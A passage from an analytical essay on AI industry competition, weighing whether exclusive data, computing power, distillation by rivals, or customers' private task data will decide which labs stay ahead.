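One weakness is the premise that computing is a commodity. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2025, and that forecasters expect 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies reserved that capacity years ahead. A lab with a unique archive but no reserved chips would have trouble using the archive. The leads in mathematics and cybersecurity are also ambiguous evidence, because a lab that collects more mathematics data usually assigns more researchers to mathematics.

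*AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) makes the broader objection that data can be valuable without being essential. Records that help with medical coding do little for chip design, so an advantage in one field rarely carries over to another. A rival can license a different collection, generate text, start from an open-weight model, or have its model look up documents while answering. Abbott, who opposes early regulation of the industry, points out that on some benchmarks the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8.04% in January 2024 but by only 1.70% in February 2025. That is good evidence about the years when labs trained on the same web text, but it predates most of the heavy spending on private data.

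A reader who replied to willdepue agreed that private data would become more valuable and concluded that its owners would benefit. If an insurer's claims records are scarce, the insurer can set the terms. The reader expects most large companies to insist that labs retain none of their data, and to switch suppliers at any hint of cheating. The reader says many publishers who sold training rights to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they value their text more highly.

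When labs compete for exclusive use of an archive, most of the profit can go to the archive's owner. Suppose sole use would earn any of three labs an extra $500 million a year. If the three bid against each other, the owner can charge nearly that much, and the winner gets a better model but hardly any more profit. A lab does well only if it finds the archive before its rivals do, or if the data is worth more to it than to them. The owner may also prefer to sell to all three, in which case none of them gains an advantage over the others.

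The same reader suggested that models could learn on the job. A company would install a copy of a model in its own systems, where the copy would keep learning from the company's work. The lab would receive none of what the copy learned, so no lab would gain a lead from it. But this requires models that learn reliably from a few examples and keep what they learn, which the reader presents as a breakthrough labs still need to make.

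Willdepue's prediction would gain support if models from different labs became steadily less alike and each lab kept its lead in its own fields for several generations, even when rivals spent as much on computing. Frequent changes in which lab leads would count against it. The OECD finds that models usually stay among the best for their price for only a few months.

### How rivals copy what exclusive data taught a model

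Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes distillation as a form of synthetic data. Labs can use it to get around a rival's exclusive data contract. Suppose a lab buys sole use of a hospital group's records and trains a model that makes better diagnoses. A rival can't buy the records, but it can send the model thousands of invented cases, keep the best answers and train on them. Only the lab's terms of service cover those answers, because the hospital's contract is limited to the records.

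Copying a model through distillation can be cheap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer can distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost $100,000. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price.

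Distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one early project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

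Sources disagree about how much rivals gain from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI infers from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly how far Chinese labs trail the leaders in computing. Distilled models also perform worse as they get smaller. On AIME, a mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

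In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes how a lab entering a new field, such as advanced physics, collects a stronger model's answers for a first round of fine-tuning. The lab then does a long stretch of filtering and reinforcement learning, which Lambert thinks now accounts for more of the final result than it used to. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Even so, distillation makes private data less exclusive, because when a lab buys such data to open up a new field, its model's answers give rivals the kind of help they can use most.

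OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but a lab can often train on an open-weight model's output lawfully and without breaking any terms of service. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi had learned from Claude's output, Inkling could have gained some of Claude's abilities through Kimi.

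Leading labs could respond to distillation by keeping their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that closing off distillation would set some Chinese labs back only temporarily, since domestic data suppliers would meet the demand. Restricting access could do more lasting harm to RL specialists that rent frontier models, because they would lose access too. Distillation therefore limits how long exclusive data can keep a lab ahead, but trying to stop it could shrink the market for base models.

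### A ceiling that every lab reaches

Suppose instead that every lab uses up the same useful text and finds no good replacement. The leaders stop improving, the others catch up within a year or two, and customers can no longer tell the base models apart. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the leaders' advantage in pretraining data was "largely illusory" from the start, because most of the text came from web pages, digitised books and public code that any team could process.

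The paper also relies on DeepSeek-R1's reported training cost of under $6 million. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $5.6 million at the H100 rate used earlier for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The figure is therefore plausible for the training run, but it leaves out the cost of the research behind the model.

Narayanan and Kapur explain why labs with equally good models would struggle to make money. Customers can compare models on hundreds of benchmarks and switch with little effort, the labs have similar costs, and competition from cheaper models makes it hard to keep prices high. Companies may invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur estimate that recovering this money in five years at a net margin of 5% would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is a quarter of the world's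 present output.

A ceiling could raise or lower the number of labs. It reduces the fixed cost F, which should make entry easier, but if the labs' models are truly identical and they compete only on price, even two labs can't recover a small F, and in theory only one would survive. In practice, some labs would merge or close, while others would continue because their owners benefit in another way, as a chipmaker does when more people use its chips. Governments might also fund labs. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle-sized powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier, so that the leaders always face a competitor.

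RL specialists would do well at first because they could choose from several cheap base models, and the next general model would be less likely to make their work obsolete. But Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to move into the specialists' business. A lab that can't earn much from its model can sell products that are harder for customers to leave, such as an agent that remembers how a company works. They cite Nathan Lambert's prediction that frontier labs will let their sales of plain model access decline to protect these more profitable products.

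This outcome is doubtful mainly because no such ceiling has appeared. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses both fell in 2026, and a lab that runs out of text can still improve its models by making them larger. It also isn't clear that followers are catching up. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by a roughly constant interval. A commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay cites a US government evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as evidence that the gap is growing.

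Prices are another test, because buyers won't pay much more for a model they consider equivalent. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 22 times as much per output token as MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model. That gap would have to shrink a great deal before anyone could call base models interchangeable. If it did, and scores on new, unpublished tests converged too, this outcome would look much more likely.

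### Computing and research decide

If synthetic text and better training methods keep making up for missing human text, the labs with the most computing power and the best researchers will stay ahead. Training methods may still improve a lot. Another reader of willdepue's essay mentions that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single electric shock, so the need for enormous amounts of data may come from current model designs rather than from learning itself.

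Epoch AI argues that labs with little computing power can't easily make up for it with better ideas. Researchers need chips to test whether an idea still works in large models, and some improvements, including the Transformer design behind nearly all language models, bring larger gains in larger training runs. Rich labs can also outbid others for staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

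Korinek and Vipra describe how this advantage could grow. A lab that uses its best model to help develop the next one will improve faster than its rivals, and in the extreme case could get far enough ahead to have a monopoly. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a large lead highly implausible. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, probably with help from AI, gives the idea more support than it had in 2024. But OpenAI's loss is also falling faster, and if several labs get the same help, none will necessarily pull ahead.

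Ideas are also hard to keep secret. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a new method the day it appeared would need perhaps three months for its own training run. A few labs would lead at any moment, and a larger group would follow at a fraction of the cost.

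Companies with enough money can still start pretraining large models. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distilling other companies' models, and that the model was competitive with others of similar size in science and coding. This shows that a newcomer to large-scale pretraining doesn't need to distill a rival's models. It is weaker evidence that data no longer matters, because few companies have access to as much software and business data as Microsoft.

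Under this outcome, scarcity would have little to do with how many labs remain. Labs' rankings should follow their computing power for research more closely than their private archives, and licence fees should stay flat or fall even as training runs grow. A well-funded lab that joined the leaders using only public and synthetic text would be particularly good evidence for this outcome.

### Task data and private records

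The last possibility is that base models become good enough for most work, and companies instead lack tasks, graders and records of how their own people do the job. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can already compare declarations and pick out odd ones, but the authority has to justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal. A slightly more intelligent model would help the authority less than reorganising its work around the model it already has.

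They add that the data needed to improve a model for such work sits on the customer's computers, and that contracts usually forbid the lab from training on it. An RL specialist could work for the customer under stricter terms and leave the improved model there. How the two would share the gain depends on who is easier to replace. If a specialised model saves a hospital group $100 million a year and five specialists could build it, they will underbid one another and the hospitals will keep most of the saving. If only one specialist has a working grader, it can charge much more. Companies such as Intercom are in the best position because their product keeps producing the data.

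Owners may find it hard to keep this advantage. Narayanan and Kapur note that companies have been reluctant to let labs train on their data, but that only one in each industry has to agree. A lab that learned claims handling from one insurer could sell the result to all the others. Every insurer then has a reason to sell before its competitors do, because its records will be worth less once a lab has trained on similar ones. Labs can also sell agents that join a company's teams and gradually learn what its staff know.

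Specialists also face the risk that the next general model will beat theirs, as GPT-5.4 did on Cursor's own test. The best sign that value was shifting to specialists would be a group of them keeping their lead and their prices through two or three new generations of general models. The best sign that it was shifting to record owners would be payments that continue for as long as a model uses their data, instead of a single fee.

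This outcome wouldn't by itself reduce the number of pretraining labs, but it depends on having more than one. A specialist that can choose among Kimi, GLM and Nemotron pays little or nothing for its base model. If one lab controlled the only base model good enough for the work, it could charge enough to take most of what the specialist and the record owner gained.
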